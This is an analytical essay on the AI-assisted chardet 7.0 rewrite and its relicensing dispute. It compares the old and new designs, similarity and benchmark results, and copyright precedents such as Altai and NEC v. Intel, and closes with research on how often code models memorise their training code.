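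Claude's reading of the old source on 27 February is harder to defend. Blanchard wanted programs written for chardet 6 to keep working, so version 7.0 had to accept the same options. Although he hadn't told Claude to look at the old source, its subagents decided to check how the options behaved and read all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py` on GitHub, where the old code is public. Starting from an empty repository gave little protection because Claude could fetch the original from the internet. Blanchard concedes that the file contains Mozilla's way of assigning work to detectors and comparing their scores, and calls this "exactly the kind of exposure I was trying to avoid".

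Blanchard's best answer is that Claude had committed the detection engine two days earlier, so the file could not have shaped the engine's original design. He adds that the compatibility code from that session had bugs that took weeks to fix. He also notes that git credits him with 510 of the file's lines and Pilgrim with 32. This means less than it seems to, because git credits a line to whoever last changed it, even if Blanchard only renamed a variable in a line Pilgrim wrote.

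According to the log, Claude never opened the files that did most of the detection in older versions of chardet, except to search the language models for encoding names. It ran those versions to see what they returned, and read the published documentation and some bug reports. GNU's programmers could study UNIX in much the same way, but they could not open the UNIX equivalent of `universaldetector.py` without breaking GNU's rule.

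### One sentence in two designs

A French sentence that begins "Le café est une boisson très populaire" shows how the two versions differ. When it is saved in Windows-1252, "é" is byte 233 and the space after it is byte 32.

Version 6.0.0 starts with quick checks, which chardet's *How it works* lists in order. It looks for a byte order mark, a short signature that some programs put at the start of a file. Then it looks for the null bytes typical of the UTF-16 and UTF-32 encodings, and for the escape sequences that some East Asian encodings use. It finds none of these, but 233 is outside ASCII, the basic set of English characters, so the program runs its probers.

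A prober is an object that tests for one encoding and keeps a record as it reads. The prober for UTF-8, the standard encoding on the web, uses a state machine, which is a table of which kinds of byte may follow which. In UTF-8, byte 233 starts a three-byte character, so the next byte must be between 128 and 191. Here the next byte is a space, so the prober rules out UTF-8. The space also rules out the main Chinese, Japanese and Korean encodings.

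That leaves hundreds of probers for encodings with one byte per character, each for one combination of encoding and language. Each prober ranks every character in the sentence by how common it is in the prober's language, then looks up each pair of neighbouring characters in a table with four grades of likelihood. The prober for French in Windows-1252 finds many likely pairs and ends with a high score. The program picks the encoding with the highest score, or the more modern encoding when two scores are very close.

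Version 7.0 runs the sentence through 12 functions in a fixed order instead of using probers. Each function either returns an answer or passes on a shorter list of candidates. The first three make the same quick checks as before. The next four find that the sentence isn't binary data, contains no label naming its encoding, isn't pure ASCII and isn't valid UTF-8. The eighth tries to decode the sentence in each remaining encoding with Python's own decoders and drops any encoding that fails. Two more check whether any remaining East Asian candidates are plausible.

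The eleventh function does the scoring. It counts every pair of neighbouring bytes, which gives a list *x* of 256 × 256 numbers, and compares it with a stored list *m* for each language and encoding. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

cos(*x*, *m*) = Σ*xᵢmᵢ* / (√Σ*xᵢ*² × √Σ*mᵢ*²)

The score is 1 if the pairs occur in exactly the model's proportions, and 0 if the two lists have no pairs in common. Pairs that are common everywhere get less weight. The last function chooses between the leading candidates when they are close, partly by checking bytes that they would decode differently.

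The current release of chardet gives Windows-1252 and two closely related encodings the same score, 0.31, for this sentence. All three turn the bytes into the same French text, so the tie is harmless. MacRoman, an old Apple encoding, scores 0.30 and would produce "cafÈ". Chardet's current manual, *How It Works*, lists 13 stages because version 7.3.0 added a check for file types such as PNG and PDF.

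At the broadest level, the two designs are more alike than Blanchard's comparison suggests. Both make the same three checks first, in the same order, and leave the statistics until late. The manual for version 6 even describes its stages as a "pipeline of probers". Blanchard answers that detectors unrelated to chardet follow the same strategy, and cites Google's, IBM's and one that Henri Sivonen wrote from scratch for Firefox. IBM's is the weakest example, because it drew on the same Mozilla research paper as chardet.

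Below that level the differences are large. Claude replaced the hand-written state machines with Python's decoders, and the four grades of likelihood with a continuous score. Version 6.0.0 had about 10,600 lines of ordinary Python and another 282,800 lines of generated language tables, while version 7.0 has about 4,000 lines in total and keeps its language data in binary files. Translating version 6.0.0 line by line or renaming things in it could not have produced version 7.0.

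Some of the new design may have come from charset-normalizer, chardet's main rival. Its developers complain that version 7 uses two of their ideas without credit: trying Python's decoders first, and measuring how similar pairs of encodings are. They also say that chardet took over some of their test files. Anyone may reuse an idea, so their complaint about the ideas is more about courtesy than copyright. If they are right, that would also help Blanchard in his dispute with Pilgrim, because an important part of version 7 would have come from somewhere other than the old chardet.

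### What the similarity tools measured

Blanchard compared the versions with three tools, including JPlag, which universities use to catch plagiarism. JPlag turns each program into a sequence of tokens such as "assignment" or "function call", ignoring names and layout, and looks for matching runs. It measured an average similarity of 0.04% between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, with a maximum of 1.30%.

The average is almost meaningless because JPlag calculates it from the combined length of both programs, and generated tables make 6.0.0 enormous. Even if Claude had copied every line of version 7.0 from version 6.0.0, the average would have been only about 3%. The maximum is more useful because it gives the matching share of the shorter program. The 1.30% maximum comes from three matches: one between two lists of imports, one between two pieces of routine command-line code, and one between a list of language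 codes and a list of settings that happen to have the same pattern.

Most earlier releases scored between 81% and 99% against the previous release. Version 3.0.0 scored only 37% against 2.3.0, although Blanchard had mainly standardised names and added some features. So a score can fall a long way without a rewrite, but no earlier maximum score was close to 1.30%.

Copydetect compares programs file by file, taking fingerprints of short stretches of code and checking how many reappear. It found an average similarity of 3.30% and a maximum of 59.21%. The maximum was for `__main__.py`, a three-line file that starts the command-line tool. Most Python packages have a similar file, so this match is weak evidence of copying.

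The old `universaldetector.py` and the new `detector.py` have a 10% match. Part of it is the public interface, which Blanchard kept on purpose. But both files also count null bytes in a similar way and contain a table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard writes that anyone would arrive at these independently from the Unicode specification. Another programmer might, but his log lists a table of encoding names among the things the subagents took from the old file. If it is the same table, Claude didn't arrive at it independently.

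The third tool, `git blame`, reports who last changed each line. It credits Pilgrim with all 7,188 lines of version 1.0, 1,207 lines of version 6.0.0 and none of version 7.0, even on the setting that searches hardest for copied lines. It credits Blanchard with all 3,931 lines of version 7.0, which Claude wrote, evidently because git records who submitted a line rather than who or what composed it. In its later release notes, chardet (2026) credits changes to "Dan Blanchard via Claude".

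All three tools check for old code in the new program, and they found almost none. They are much worse at detecting a borrowed design, or a translation such as the Lisp version of chardet that Corbet imagines, so the legal question remains open.

### Speed and accuracy

Published claims about version 7, all based on the project's own benchmarks, range from 41 to 359 times the speed of version 6.0.0 and from 96.8% to 99.7% accuracy. The figures differ because both the program and the tests kept changing.

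| Version tested | Test files | Accuracy | Accuracy of 6.0.0 | Files per second | Files per second, 6.0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0, at release | 2,179 | 96.8% | 94.5% | 494 | 12 |
| 7.0, revised benchmark | 2,510 | 98.1% | 88.2% | 546 | 13 |
| 7.4.0 | 2,517 | 99.3% | 88.2% | 551 | 12 |
| 7.7.0 | 3,138 | 99.7% | 84.4% | 3,125 | 9 |

At release, chardet's *Performance* page showed version 7.0 leading version 6.0.0 by 2.3 percentage points. Within days, a revised version of the page showed a lead of 9.9 points. Most of that change came from a lower score for 6.0.0, and since its code was the same, the tests must have become harder for it. Version 7.0 also improved, failing on 69 files in the first benchmark and 47 in the second, although the second had 331 more files.

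The speed gain is much larger than the accuracy gain. Version 7.0 processed 494 files a second when compiled into machine code, 41 times as many as the 12 that version 6.0.0 processed. In ordinary Python, it was 28 times as fast as 6.0.0. Version 7.7.0 reached 3,125 files a second, but much of that increase came from further compilation, because the same version processes 771 in ordinary Python.

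In chardet's accuracy tests, every detector gets credit for naming a larger encoding that includes the right one. By version 7.4.0 the project was also excluding its test files from the data used to train the language models, so earlier scores may have benefited from some overlap. In charset-normalizer's test on a different set of about 400 files, chardet 7.1 scored 89% and charset-normalizer scored 97%. Each library scores higher on its own project's test files, so neither result shows which is more accurate in ordinary use.

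### The dispute since March

Pilgrim began his complaint by thanking the maintainers and calling chardet a success story for free software. He then argued that modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL, and that the maintainers' claim that version 7.0 was a complete rewrite was irrelevant because they had had "ample exposure" to the original. He added that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights.

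Blanchard admitted the exposure to the old code and agreed that there had been no clean room. But he said a clean room is only a way to make sure that new code doesn't derive from old code, which he could show directly by measuring the similarity of the two programs. His first measurements gave nearly the same JPlag maximum as his later ones. He was wrong, however, to claim that he had started with no access to the old source, at least if he meant that Claude had none during the rewrite. Pilgrim argued from what the maintainers knew and Blanchard from what the new program contains, so neither man's evidence could persuade the other.

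On 24 March 2026 Blanchard moved version 7.3.0 from the MIT licence to 0BSD, and chardet extended the change to all earlier 7.x releases. He explained that this avoided the question of whether anyone can own the copyright in AI-generated code. MIT requires a copyright notice, which would make little sense if nobody owned the copyright. The change doesn't resolve Pilgrim's objection, because if version 7 contains protected expression from the old code, Blanchard had no more right to release it under 0BSD than under MIT. Meeker makes the same point, though she also calls the rewrite one of the more conscientious efforts of its kind she has seen.

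By early April the repository had no open issues, according to ecosyste.ms, so Pilgrim's complaint was no longer open there. Nobody appears to have taken the matter to court. Version 7.7.0, released on 18 October 2026, is still under 0BSD. According to its description, no release since version 7 derives from the original code.

Many users have moved to the new version, often without deciding to, because package managers upgrade libraries automatically. According to pepy.tech's *chardet* page in July 2026, version 7.4.3 made up 39.5% of the previous quarter's downloads and the LGPL version 5.2.0 made up 36.9%. These counts include downloads by automated systems, and a project may stay on an old version for reasons unrelated to the licence. Also in July, Anavi (2026) proposed a patch, *python3-chardet*, to upgrade chardet from 6.0.0 to 7.4.3 in the Yocto Project, which provides tools for building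 Linux systems for devices. The project's tracker marks the patch as rejected, but the licence may not have been the reason. In August, the charset-normalizer project was still citing chardet's "license ambiguity" as a reason to switch.

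## Copying code and reproducing behaviour in copyright law

Sanfilippo's second premise is that a properly done AI rewrite reproduces what a program does without copying its protected expression. Courts have separated ideas from expression for well over a century, and the most important American software case on this distinction was about a rewrite.

### Ideas and expression

Charles Selden wrote a book that explained a bookkeeping system and included ruled forms for using it. A man named Baker later published forms with much the same lines and headings. In 1879 the US Supreme Court held in Baker v. Selden that the copyright covered Selden's explanation but not his system. Baker could use the forms too, since nobody could use the system without them. Congress later put the rule into the Copyright Act, which denies protection to any idea, procedure, process, system or method of operation.

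This rule is hard to apply to programs because Congress treats a program as a literary work, but nearly all of its text describes a method of operation. Copyright in a literary work also extends beyond the exact words, so a novelist who rewrites every sentence of another writer's book but keeps the plot, characters and order of scenes can still infringe. Judge Learned Hand explained in 1930 that if the right stopped at the text, "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". He added that anyone can describe a work in more and more general terms until the description covers only ideas. He thought nobody would ever fix the exact point where that happens.

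The most general description of the old chardet is a program that guesses encodings, and nobody can own that idea. A more specific description is its strategy of running quick checks first and statistical ones last. The arrangement of probers, each with its own running score, is more specific still, and the Python text is the most specific level.

In Whelan v. Jaslow (1986), a dispute over software for dental laboratories, a federal appeals court treated the program's overall purpose as its only idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. That rule would count against Blanchard, because chardet 6.0.0 and 7.0 begin with the same three checks in the same order, and a program could guess encodings in some other way. Several courts rejected the rule, and most scholars thought it protected far too much.

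Sanfilippo, writing as antirez, lists structure among the things that copyright covers. He then says that the problem arises when the logic matches the original "almost line by line", but a program can infringe with much less similarity than that.

### The Altai test

Many American courts now follow the approach of Judge Walker (1992) in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc*. Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, let the program run under different operating systems. A programmer, Arney, left for a competitor, Altai, and took ADAPTER's source code with him. He secretly used it to write a similar component, OSCAR. About 30% of OSCAR 3.4 came from ADAPTER.

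Altai learned of the copying when Computer Associates sued in 1988. The company locked away Arney's copy, kept him off the project and gave the rewrite to eight programmers who had never worked on OSCAR. They started from a description of the operating-system services that Altai's own scheduler needed. They finished OSCAR 3.5 about six months later, and Altai sent it to existing customers as a free upgrade. Altai accepted that it owed $364,444 for version 3.4. Computer Associates argued that version 3.5 also infringed, because it kept ADAPTER's structure even though it contained none of ADAPTER's code.

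The court ruled for Altai on version 3.5 and told trial judges to work in three steps. A judge first describes the older program at every level, from its code up to its purpose (abstraction). The judge then removes everything that copyright does not protect (filtration). Finally, the judge looks for the remaining material in the newer program and considers how important any copied material was to the older one (comparison).

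Filtration, the main step of the test, removes ideas, public-domain material, and any expression that a programmer can hardly avoid when using those ideas. If efficiency leaves only one or two practical ways to do a task, the expression has "merged" with the idea and anyone may use it. Filtration also removes anything determined by outside circumstances, such as the hardware, the other programs that this one must work with, or ordinary programming practice. This last exclusion comes from cases about books and films. The same court had once refused to protect beer-hall scenes in works about the Hindenburg disaster, because such scenes were standard in stories about Nazi Germany.

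Little of ADAPTER was left after that. The operating system and the programs that used ADAPTER determined its list of services, and its overall organisation was obvious to anyone who knew what it did. A few lists of parameters and short commands resembled protected parts of ADAPTER, but they contributed too little to the whole program to matter.

Walker wanted judges to filter the older program. He worried that a judge who started from the newer one might give too little weight to a small piece of copying that was vital to the original. Blanchard's similarity scores have the same weakness, because they measure how much text matches without accounting for how important that text was to the original.

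### The test applied to chardet

Blanchard invokes the Altai test in his defence. He compares the two architectures, then argues that each overlap his tools found is unprotected. Walker's opinion supports this in principle, because it quotes an earlier ruling that two programs are not substantially similar if all their similarities come from common ideas. But the argument requires a complete list of similarities, and the tools don't check for shared design. A judge would start with the design of version 6.0.0.

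Its most distinctive feature is the prober hierarchy. Group probers pass each chunk of bytes to all their members, every member updates its own score, and the group reports the best one. The unrelated detectors that Blanchard cites are good evidence that the general strategy is an unprotected idea. But they carry it out in different ways, which suggests that Mozilla's programmers had a real choice in designing the hierarchy. A judge might well decide that at least part of the hierarchy is protected. The comparison step would still favour Blanchard, because version 7.0 has no probers.

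Both versions count null bytes to recognise UTF-16, an encoding that gives most characters two bytes each. In one form of UTF-16, "café" becomes 99, 0, 97, 0, 102, 0, 233, 0. Every second byte is zero, as in almost any text in a western European language. A program recognising UTF-16 without a signature at the start of the file will naturally look for this pattern. The method is therefore either an idea or an expression that has merged with the idea. The cut-off for how many nulls are enough is more arbitrary. If both versions used the same unusual number, that would suggest copying, but a court would be unlikely to protect a single number.

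The encoding equivalence map is a harder case. It pairs an older encoding with a newer or larger one that can stand in for it, such as EUC-KR with CP949, a larger Korean encoding. Blanchard calls these pairs facts that anyone could get from the Unicode specification. Anyone may copy facts, but copyright can cover an original selection of them, and not every entry follows from the facts alone. The map pairs ASCII with Windows-1252, although ASCII text is equally valid in UTF-8 and dozens of other encodings. The standard that web browsers follow, which isn't the one Blanchard names, makes the same choice, so he has a good argument that an outside standard dictated the entry. He also appears to have added the renaming option that uses this kind of map, years after Pilgrim left. If so, he probably owns the selection anyway.

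Version 7.0 copies the public interface deliberately. Programs written for chardet call a function named `detect` and expect an encoding and a confidence score in return, and a replacement with other names would break them. Under Altai, a judge filters out elements dictated by outside circumstances, including compatibility. In Oracle's dispute with Google, however, another appeals court held in 2014 that the relevant constraints are those on the original author. Nothing forced Mozilla or Pilgrim to choose these names. Even so, chardet's interface consists of a few short names and options, which leaves little for copyright to protect.

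Pilgrim also faces an ownership problem. A plaintiff must own the copyright in whatever the defendant copied, and a person who makes a derivative work owns only what he adds. Pilgrim translated Mozilla's detector into Python, so his share is mostly the Python wording, and version 7.0 contains none of his lines. If some of the old architecture survives, the claim would probably belong to Mozilla.

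### Translation and new structure

Corbet argues against relying on similarity scores. If a language model translated chardet into Lisp, he writes, the scores would be very low, but most people would agree that the Lisp version derived from the original. Similarly, a model asked to rewrite code in a different style could produce a version that a similarity checker would score as entirely new.

He is right about the law as well as the tools. The Copyright Act lists translation as its first example of a derivative work. In Whelan, the court found infringement even though the accused program was in a different programming language from the original. The Whelan test has since lost favour, but the Altai test also protects a program's structure. Low similarity scores therefore rule out little beyond wholesale copying of the text.

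Blanchard has a better answer than the similarity scores, which is that version 7.0 is organised differently from the old program. A diagram of the old probers would not help a programmer find anything in it. In a translation, each part of the old program has a counterpart in the new one. The Lisp translation of chardet would still have a prober for French in Windows-1252, which would rank the same characters, look up the same pairs in a table with the same four grades, and arrive at the same score.

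Comparing the two programs' answers is another way to check for copying. A faithful translation gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. The gap in accuracy between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0 on the project's revised benchmark means they must disagree on roughly 250 files or more. That rules out a faithful translation, though not one that somebody later improved. The files that both versions get wrong would be more revealing. If both often made the same strange mistake, one that the old design explains and the new design doesn't, that would suggest borrowing. Anyone could check this, because the test files and both programs are public.

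The transcripts and commit history are also relevant. Blanchard's log does not show Claude opening the old prober files one by one and writing a replacement for each, as it probably would have done if it had been translating them.

This evidence is strong for the detection engine but weaker for the compatibility code, which Claude wrote with the whole of `universaldetector.py` in its context window. A careful expert for the other side would examine the compatibility code first. The known borrowings are small, so the expert might find copying but little that copyright protects.

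### Clean rooms as evidence

American copyright law does not require a clean room, though Pilgrim thought the maintainers' exposure to the old code settled the matter because it ruled one out. A plaintiff who lacks direct evidence of copying can show that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are substantially similar in their protected parts. Access alone is not enough. In Altai, the judges assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER's code while writing OSCAR 3.5, despite its precautions, and the company still won.

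A clean room offers a second defence because coincidental similarity does not infringe copyright. A programmer who never saw the original may lawfully write something identical to it, but one who did see it has to show that any remaining similarities are unprotected or trivial. Sanfilippo is therefore right that a clean room mainly makes a lawsuit easier to win. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), a draft guide by trade-secret lawyers, similarly describes the procedure as a way to reduce risk and document independent work. It adds that a company can set up a clean room after somebody has accused it.

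In 1984 NEC, a Japanese chipmaker, launched two processors that could run programs written for Intel's 8086 and 8088. Intel said NEC had copied its microcode, the small internal program that tells a processor how to carry out each instruction. Babbage (2023) reports in *Intel vs NEC*, a history of the case, that an NEC engineer who worked on the new microcode had earlier extracted and studied Intel's. The two companies' microcode also had some suspicious similarities, including the same way of dealing with a hardware bug.

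While the case between NEC and Intel was pending, NEC's lawyers hired Gary Davidian, an engineer who had never seen Intel's microcode. Another engineer studied Intel's chip and wrote a specification, from which Davidian wrote new microcode in 15 days. His version shared some of the similarities to Intel's microcode found in NEC's original. The judge called Davidian's version "compelling evidence" because it suggested that the hardware would force those similarities on anyone writing the microcode. In 1989 he ruled that NEC's original microcode, whose author had studied Intel's, did not infringe, so NEC did not need to replace it with Davidian's.

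The judge also ruled that Intel had lost its copyright because some of its licensees sold chips without a copyright notice. Tech Monitor called this a comparatively minor point, since the judge had found no infringement anyway. Intel lost the case but established that copyright covers microcode, and the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory* reports that Intel presented the result as a success.

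*NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.* (1989) is the best precedent for a rewriter who knew the original. Judge Gray held that a defendant who says there were few ways to express an idea should have to prove it. Blanchard has only asserted that anyone would arrive at the same equivalence map. He could ask a programmer who has never seen chardet to write one from the published standards. If the two maps were much the same, he would have the kind of evidence that helped NEC.

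### The other cases Blanchard cites

Blanchard writes that courts have "upheld" clean-room versions of IBM's BIOS, the built-in program that starts a PC, even though they overlapped with the original far more than his rewrite does. No court appears to have done so, and he gives no measurement of the BIOSes' overlap with IBM's code. Compaq and Phoenix wrote compatible BIOSes in the early 1980s, and IBM never won or lost a copyright judgment against either company. IBM did sue Corona and Eagle for allegedly copying its code, and both settled. Like GNU's tools, the BIOS clones show what the industry came to accept.

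Sony v. Connectix (2000) concerned a program that let people play PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. Connectix's engineers had repeatedly copied Sony's BIOS while working out how the console behaved. The court found fair use mainly because Sony distributed the BIOS only in machine-readable form, and the court held that Connectix had to copy it to reach the unprotected functions inside. Blanchard attributes the ruling to the lack of infringing material in the finished product, which also helped Connectix but mattered less. Chardet's source is public, so nobody has to copy it to reach its unprotected functions. Blanchard doesn't need this defence anyway, because the LGPL already lets anyone copy and read the old code, and Pilgrim's complaint is about what the new program contains.

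In Google v. Oracle (2021), Google had copied about 11,500 lines of declarations, which list the names and forms of commands in the Java programming platform. It used them in Android so that Java programmers could use what they already knew, and wrote its own code to carry out the commands. The Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covered the declarations, and held that the copying was fair use. Blanchard reports the result correctly, and it is good support for keeping chardet's interface. But he cites it as a fallback in case anything protected survived in version 7.0, and it supports that argument much less. The Court relied on how declarations differ from other code and on Google's having built something for a new kind of device. If Claude had copied part of the detection engine, it would have done so for a program that does the same job for the same users.

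Blanchard's last case is Oracle v. Rimini Street, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in December 2024. Rimini sells support for Oracle's software. A trial judge had ruled that some of Rimini's programs were derivative works because they worked only with PeopleSoft, an Oracle product, even if they contained none of its code. The appeals court disagreed. Blanchard writes that under the decision a derivative work "must incorporate" the original's copyrighted material, and interoperability alone is not enough. This is accurate but omits that the work may incorporate the original "either literally or nonliterally", according to the summary in the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Oracle International Corporation v. Rimini Street, Inc*. Tushnet (2024) makes the same point in *Celebration on Rimini Street as it achieves significant (c)/Lanham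 Act victories*. Corbet's Lisp translation would incorporate chardet nonliterally, so the ruling doesn't rebut his point.

Lawyers disagree about how much the Rimini decision changed. Jonathan Band finds it unsurprising, because courts had long required a plaintiff to show copying of protected expression. Meeker (2025), in *9th Circuit Clarifies Derivative Works of Software*, thinks it may change how people understand copyleft, because whether the GPL covers a combined program depends heavily on what counts as a derivative work. Either way, the ruling would help a company that writes a separate program to work with a copyleft library more than it would help someone who rewrites the library.

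None of these cases involved AI. Blanchard wrote in the spring of 2026 that no court had yet ruled on an AI-assisted reimplementation.

### European law

The European Union's highest court addressed the same question in SAS Institute v. World Programming in 2012. SAS sold statistical software with its own programming language. World Programming bought copies, studied how the software behaved and wrote a competing program that could run customers' existing SAS scripts. It never had SAS's source code. The court held that copyright in a program does not cover its functions, its programming language or the format of its data files. It added that a customer may study a program to learn the ideas behind it, even if the licence forbids it.

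For anyone who works from behaviour alone, this is at least as favourable as American law. But the judges warned that World Programming might have infringed if it had obtained the source code for the language or the file format and used it to write similar elements of its own. Claude did something similar on 27 February, when its subagents read `universaldetector.py` to make the new version's options behave like the old ones. The warning would apply only if the similar elements reflected their author's own creative choices, and a threshold or a list of option names probably doesn't. Still, a European judge would probably look more closely at that session than at the rest of the rewrite.

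SAS also sued in the United States. World Programming produced evidence that many elements of SAS's program were unprotected, and the trial judge asked SAS to identify which elements were protected. SAS did not do so adequately, and it lost its appeal in 2023. Pilgrim would face the same demand, and he has not yet named any protected part of the old chardet that survives in version 7.0.

### What lawyers and other experts say

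Fontana's opinion rests on this gap. In the comment Willison (2026) quotes, he says that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified any copyrightable material in 7.0 that came from earlier versions, or offered another workable theory of how the release broke the licence. He says the comment is not legal advice and limits it to what he can see at present. He doesn't say that he compared the two programs himself, so a careful comparison could change his mind.

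Meeker thinks Fontana is "probably" right about copyright, and her doubts are mostly practical. She expects a clean-room rewrite done only to escape copyleft to cost more to maintain than compliance would, and she questions whether people will trust the result. She accepts that Blanchard also wanted better performance. Meeker also suggests that an AI can act as a neutral party between the new program and the person who knows the old code. This argument is weak here because Claude had also been exposed to the old code.

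Bruce Perens, a programmer and not a lawyer, advised against rejecting AI-written open-source programs over legal risk "at this time", as long as someone has checked that they are not too similar to other works. Blanchard quotes him comparing AI to a blender that mixes so many sources that nobody can recognise any one of them. The comparison may fit code that a model writes from its general training, but it fits much less well when the model has just read a particular file and is writing code to match it. Corbet's objection also applies to Perens's condition, since a translation could pass a similarity check.

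The German lawyer Chan-jo Jun proposed the most demanding test. By Blanchard's account, he told a Berlin conference to look past the text and ask whether the new program keeps the old one's "functionality architecture". He also conceded that relicensing could be lawful if the architecture is genuinely new, whatever tool produced it. This test is close to the Altai test, and version 7.0 does well on it. But Blanchard has an interest in the outcome, and he reports Jun's remarks only briefly.

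Bradley Kuhn, posting as bkuhn, said he was leading an analysis of the case at Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software and enforces copyleft licences. He has not reached a conclusion and warned that the work would take a long time. He advised anyone who uses chardet commercially to call a lawyer, which is reasonable advice for a company that sells a modified version of the library.

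### GNU and chardet on the same ground

GNU and chardet 7.0 both depend on the rule that anyone may write a program that behaves like another one, and neither needed a clean room. Sanfilippo's second premise is therefore correct under American law, as long as "properly done" excludes copying structure as well as text. On the evidence so far, chardet's detection engine meets that condition.

GNU faced a trade-secret risk that Blanchard doesn't. AT&T kept the UNIX source confidential, and trade-secret law can protect ideas as well as expression. In Altai, the appeals court revived the trade-secret claim on rehearing, although it had found no copyright infringement in version 3.5. A GNU contributor who had promised to keep AT&T's code secret might have created legal trouble by reusing a method from it, even without copying a line. chardet's source has been public since 2006, so it contains no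 trade secrets.

Copyright law was also less settled when GNU's programmers were writing their tools. Courts decided Whelan in 1986 and Altai in 1992. Under Whelan, a tool that copied the internal organisation of its UNIX counterpart might have infringed even if every line was new. Stallman's advice to organise each tool differently was a sensible precaution, whether or not he had Whelan in mind.

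GNU's position is stronger on access, because it told contributors not to consult UNIX source while they worked, whereas Claude consulted chardet's source. But Blanchard has stronger evidence, since he published both programs and a record of how Claude wrote the new one. Nobody has published a comparable record for `ls` or `grep`, so people who trust GNU's legal position are relying mainly on its rules and on AT&T's failure to sue.

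If a court did find protected material in version 7.0, it would most likely be in the compatibility code, which Blanchard could rewrite without changing the detection engine. Stallman did much the same with the last of Gosling's code. Blanchard would still be responsible for the copies he had already distributed, as Altai was for OSCAR 3.4, but he could keep the new licence for the rest.

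## Prior exposure to the original code

A programmer who has read a program may still write a competing one, but could also copy from it, knowingly or not. Sanfilippo thinks such exposure doesn't affect whether a rewrite is acceptable, while Pilgrim thinks it settled the chardet dispute before anyone compared the code. Both treat exposure as a single thing, but GNU's contributors, Blanchard and Claude had encountered the original code in different ways, some of which make copying much easier than others.

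### Four kinds of exposure

GNU expected some of its contributors to have vague memories of UNIX source code. Someone who had read the source of `sort` years earlier might recall that it sorted the input in pieces and then merged them, but not what the variables were called. That person would mostly remember the method, which copyright doesn't protect. But people can also copy expression without noticing. In 1976 a federal judge in New York ruled that George Harrison had infringed copyright by subconsciously copying "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". A tune is short, though, and few people could unknowingly reproduce several hundred lines of C.

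After more than 12 years as chardet's maintainer, Blanchard knew its structure, names and faults, and Meeker writes that this knowledge "could not be cleansed". He didn't type the new code, so his knowledge could reach it only through his requirements, his choice of files for Claude to read, and his corrections. A requirement that the program run fast carries over nothing from the old code, but his request that each encoding keep its era from version 6.0.0 carried over the whole classification, though he had written that classification himself. His familiarity was also a safeguard, because a reviewer who knows the old code well is more likely to recognise a piece of it in the new program.

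Claude was exposed to chardet's code during training. A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text, and training adjusts its parameters to make the correct token more likely. A passage that appears once in the training data usually contributes only to general patterns, but if it appears many times, the model may become able to reproduce it word for word. Corbet assumed that Claude's training data included all previous versions of chardet. That is slightly too broad, because Blanchard says 5.2.0 was the latest version available when Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6.

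Claude also had context exposure, because it read several old files during the rewrite. A model can copy text from its context exactly, since it computes each new token from that context. On 27 February, for example, Claude reported from the old source that a constant was called `MINIMUM_THRESHOLD`, not `MINIMUM_CONFIDENCE`, and that its value was 0.20. A programmer or a model working from memory might guess the wrong name, but either could read the correct one from the open file.

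Having the original code in Claude's context left visible traces in version 7.0. When Claude prepared text for training chardet's language models, it used the same character substitutions as the old program. Blanchard replies that the substitutions are facts, and that straight quotation marks are the only correct substitute in an encoding without curly ones. He is right about that example. The code around the substitutions also differs, using simple tables where the old program used one function with a chain of conditions.

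### What Claude remembered

To find out how much Claude had retained from training, Blanchard asked it to describe chardet's architecture in as much detail as it could, without searching the web or running commands. He then checked the description against version 5.2.0.

Claude did best on the state machines, which the old program used to test whether bytes were valid in a given encoding. It correctly recalled that each machine has two tables. One sorts the 256 possible byte values into classes, and the other gives the next state for each combination of current state and class. Claude illustrated this with the bytes 196 and 227. In UTF-8, 196 starts a two-byte character and 227 cannot be its second byte, so the machine reports an error. In the Chinese encoding GB2312, the same bytes make the character 你. They are also valid in a Japanese encoding, and Claude explained that chardet would therefore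 compare how common the characters are in each language.

The description also contained mistakes. Claude got the prober class hierarchy wrong, left out the probers for MacRoman and two Korean encodings, and gave the wrong formula for confidence in UTF-8. It also invented the names `ME_ONE`, `ME_TWO` and `ME_THREE` for states that the old code only numbers. Claude made another error that isn't on Blanchard's list when it said the state `ITS_ME` means the machine has read a complete valid character. In chardet's code, `ITS_ME` means the bytes have identified the encoding for certain, and an ordinary character returns the machine to its starting state.

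Blanchard concludes that Claude had far more than a superficial knowledge of chardet but not a reliable copy of its source. The first claim is clearly right. The second is plausible, but this test can't establish it because he asked for a description rather than code. A model may describe a file badly and still be able to continue it accurately from its opening lines. Claude's correct answers also don't prove that it had memorised code, since chardet's manual and the Mozilla research paper behind the library explain much of the same design. A better test would give Claude the first few lines of each old file and measure how closely its continuation matched the original.

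### How often models reproduce training code

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on four open-source models in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. They took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the training data, in five programming languages, and kept those with logic an owner might want to protect. They gave each model a function's opening line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and had it generate the rest.

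A good model can produce an obvious function without having memorised it, so a match alone is not proof. The researchers therefore repeated the test on an earlier version of each model, from before the training stage that used those functions. They counted a function as memorised only if the later version reproduced it and the earlier one did not.

By that measure, the models had memorised between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions almost word for word. The researchers also looked for functions whose behaviour a model had reproduced with different text. An AI coding agent wrote about ten test inputs for each function and ran both the original and the model's version. The researchers counted the two as equivalent if at least 80% of the results matched. The models had memorised between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions in this way. For the largest model, comparing the text would have missed 92% of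 the functions that the behavioural test flagged.

These rates come from prompting a model with the original's opening, which is a much stronger cue than a list of requirements, so they don't mean that 1% of what a model writes is copied. Meeus and colleagues also acknowledge that the later versions had trained on other data, so some of the matches may reflect better programming rather than memory.

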